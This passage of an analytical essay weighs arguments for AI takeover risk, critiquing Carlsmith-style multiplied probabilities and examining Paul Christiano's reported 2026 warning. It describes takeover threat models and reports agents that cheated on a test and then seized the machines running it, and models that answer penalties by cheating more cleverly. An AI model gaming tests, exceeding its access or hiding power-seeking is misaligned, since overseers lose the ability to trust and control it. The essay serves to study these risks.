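Suppose the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend mainly on whether engineers understand what goes on inside their machines. If they do, each premise has a 10% chance of being true. If they don't, each has a 90% chance. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely. The chance that all three premises hold is then the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is about 37%. Someone who considers each premise separately will give it 50%, and multiplying the three gives only 12.5%. Each premise should instead be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. This gives 50%, then 82%, then 89%, because each premise that turns out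 to be true makes it more likely that the engineers don't understand their machines.

The number of premises also affects the result. Some people are reluctant to give any claim a probability above 90%. If they assign 90% to each of six premises, they get 53%, but if they split each premise in two, they get 28%. To check for this, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This isn't a strong test, because he already knew the answer and tried to make the versions agree. A very short argument has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things have to happen. The single claim "AI will take over" contains nearly everything on Carlsmith's list.

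The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Scientists might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that didn't meet the definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound for power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. He leaves out catastrophes in which no machine seeks power. This makes a big difference in the insect column, where the 0.0003% excludes drones that people use as weapons and machines that can copy themselves, so it doesn't measure the chance that simple machines contribute to a disaster.

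Some of these problems raise the result and others lower it, and forecasters who don't multiply still have to deal with them. Multiplying the superforecasters' six estimates gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast of 1%. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median forecast for each premise may come from a different person. But it is a reason to ignore small differences between such results and pay more attention to which premise people disagree about.

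### Christiano's warning of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his opening remarks. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks only for himself.

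Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the president of the United States, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. The claim is about loss of control, so a takeover would count even if everyone survived, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

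"High" is harder to pin down. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to work from, so any number is an opinion. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-November he thought the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also told his audience in Toronto that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect that condition to hold, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as his forecast.

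#### The definition and the standard

Christiano doesn't define intelligence in the lecture's opening or in his statement, and one of the first readers to comment on the statement asked what "superintelligence" meant. Christiano's argument works with the goal-based definition, because it only requires machines that are extremely good at achieving the goals they pursue. They don't have to be conscious or wise, or to resemble people. He can use that meaning throughout, so the argument doesn't rely on equivocation.

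Christiano uses two standards of comparison. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said there was a reasonable chance that within a year developers would produce systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. In October, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he had spoken of systems that it would be "very hard for humanity to prevail" against if they fought us. The second standard compares the machines with everyone on Earth, including governments and armies, and the description fits Ruth's machine almost exactly.

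The comparison with humanity is the better one for this threat, but the standard already includes the ability that the argument has to establish, because a machine that could defeat humanity could take over. The argument then depends almost entirely on the prediction that someone will build such a machine soon and the claim that it would want to fight.

Christiano's warning fails under the lower standards. Robots with beetle-level intelligence won't be running the world in 2029. Machines with the abilities of an average adult would have to rely on their large numbers, as in Karnofsky's argument. Christiano does expect large numbers, but of more capable machines. In his second lecture, he said that in four years there could be billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member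 says* (2026).

#### The abilities it requires

In his September statement, Christiano relies on an intelligence explosion that would begin once AI can do all of AI research. He thinks the feedback might be strong enough to outweigh the kind of obstacle Thorstad describes. The field could then make more algorithmic progress in six months than it had in nearly a decade, and he believes the result would be superintelligence. Meanwhile, developers train agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

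The claim therefore holds only if machines can run a whole research programme, tend to seek power, and have the means to win a conflict. Christiano's second lecture covers those means, including hacking, persuasion, control of robots and drones, and new weapons. A machine might not need all of these means, but it would need enough to survive people's attempts to shut it down.

Christiano's main evidence for the first requirement is the speed of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI did acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40% in a year. He also said that AI had achieved more in mathematics during October than mathematicians had in the previous decade. Over two months he raised his estimated chance of a sustained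 acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

The freelance benchmark seems more relevant than the mathematics, because it includes many kinds of paid work. Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, where testing a new training method may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. According to BetaKit, Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but he points out that companies are also investing far more in automating it. Three researchers from METR spent weeks at Anthropic examining confidential data and came to a similar conclusion, according to Christiano, but they couldn't publish the results.

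His evidence for the second requirement comes from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July. Christiano and Wiblin say that the agents behaved almost as they would have in an attempted takeover. The agents escalated from cheating in a test to taking over the computers that ran it. But they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't treat humans as obstacles, which are large differences. The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that break rules to get a better score, but much weaker evidence that such agents would go on to fight governments.

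If Christiano's 10% risk comes almost entirely from superintelligence, his own figures imply at least a 30% chance that a superintelligence would take over. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the interviewer summarises him as giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development, and he presumably thinks it less likely once he allows for a slowdown. The illustrative column above gives an 18% chance of takeover. His figure may be higher partly because he is pessimistic about control. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working.

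#### What would count for or against it

A year without a takeover would be very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose Ruth puts the risk for the year at 10% and Karim puts it at 0.1%. Ruth then gives a 90% chance of no takeover and Karim gives 99.9%, so a year without one favours Karim by only about 1.1 to 1. It would be even weaker evidence if developers had followed Christiano's advice to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

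It is better to watch for evidence on each step of the argument. Evidence for Christiano's claim would include agents that choose good research questions without human help, and algorithms that improve faster as agents take over more of the work. If companies ran far more agents and progress didn't speed up, that would suggest bottlenecks were holding it back. Tests of hacking would be more informative if skilled defenders were trying to stop the machine. For the tendency to seek power, the best sign would be a fall in cheating as models become more capable, provided the models couldn't tell they were being tested. Christiano warns that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, so fewer detected cases wouldn't be enough.

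Other researchers have made predictions that will be easier to check. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. By the end of that year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040. If 2027 ends with robots folding laundry and people still directing the research, Christiano's timing will look less plausible, but this wouldn't affect his account of what a superintelligence could do.
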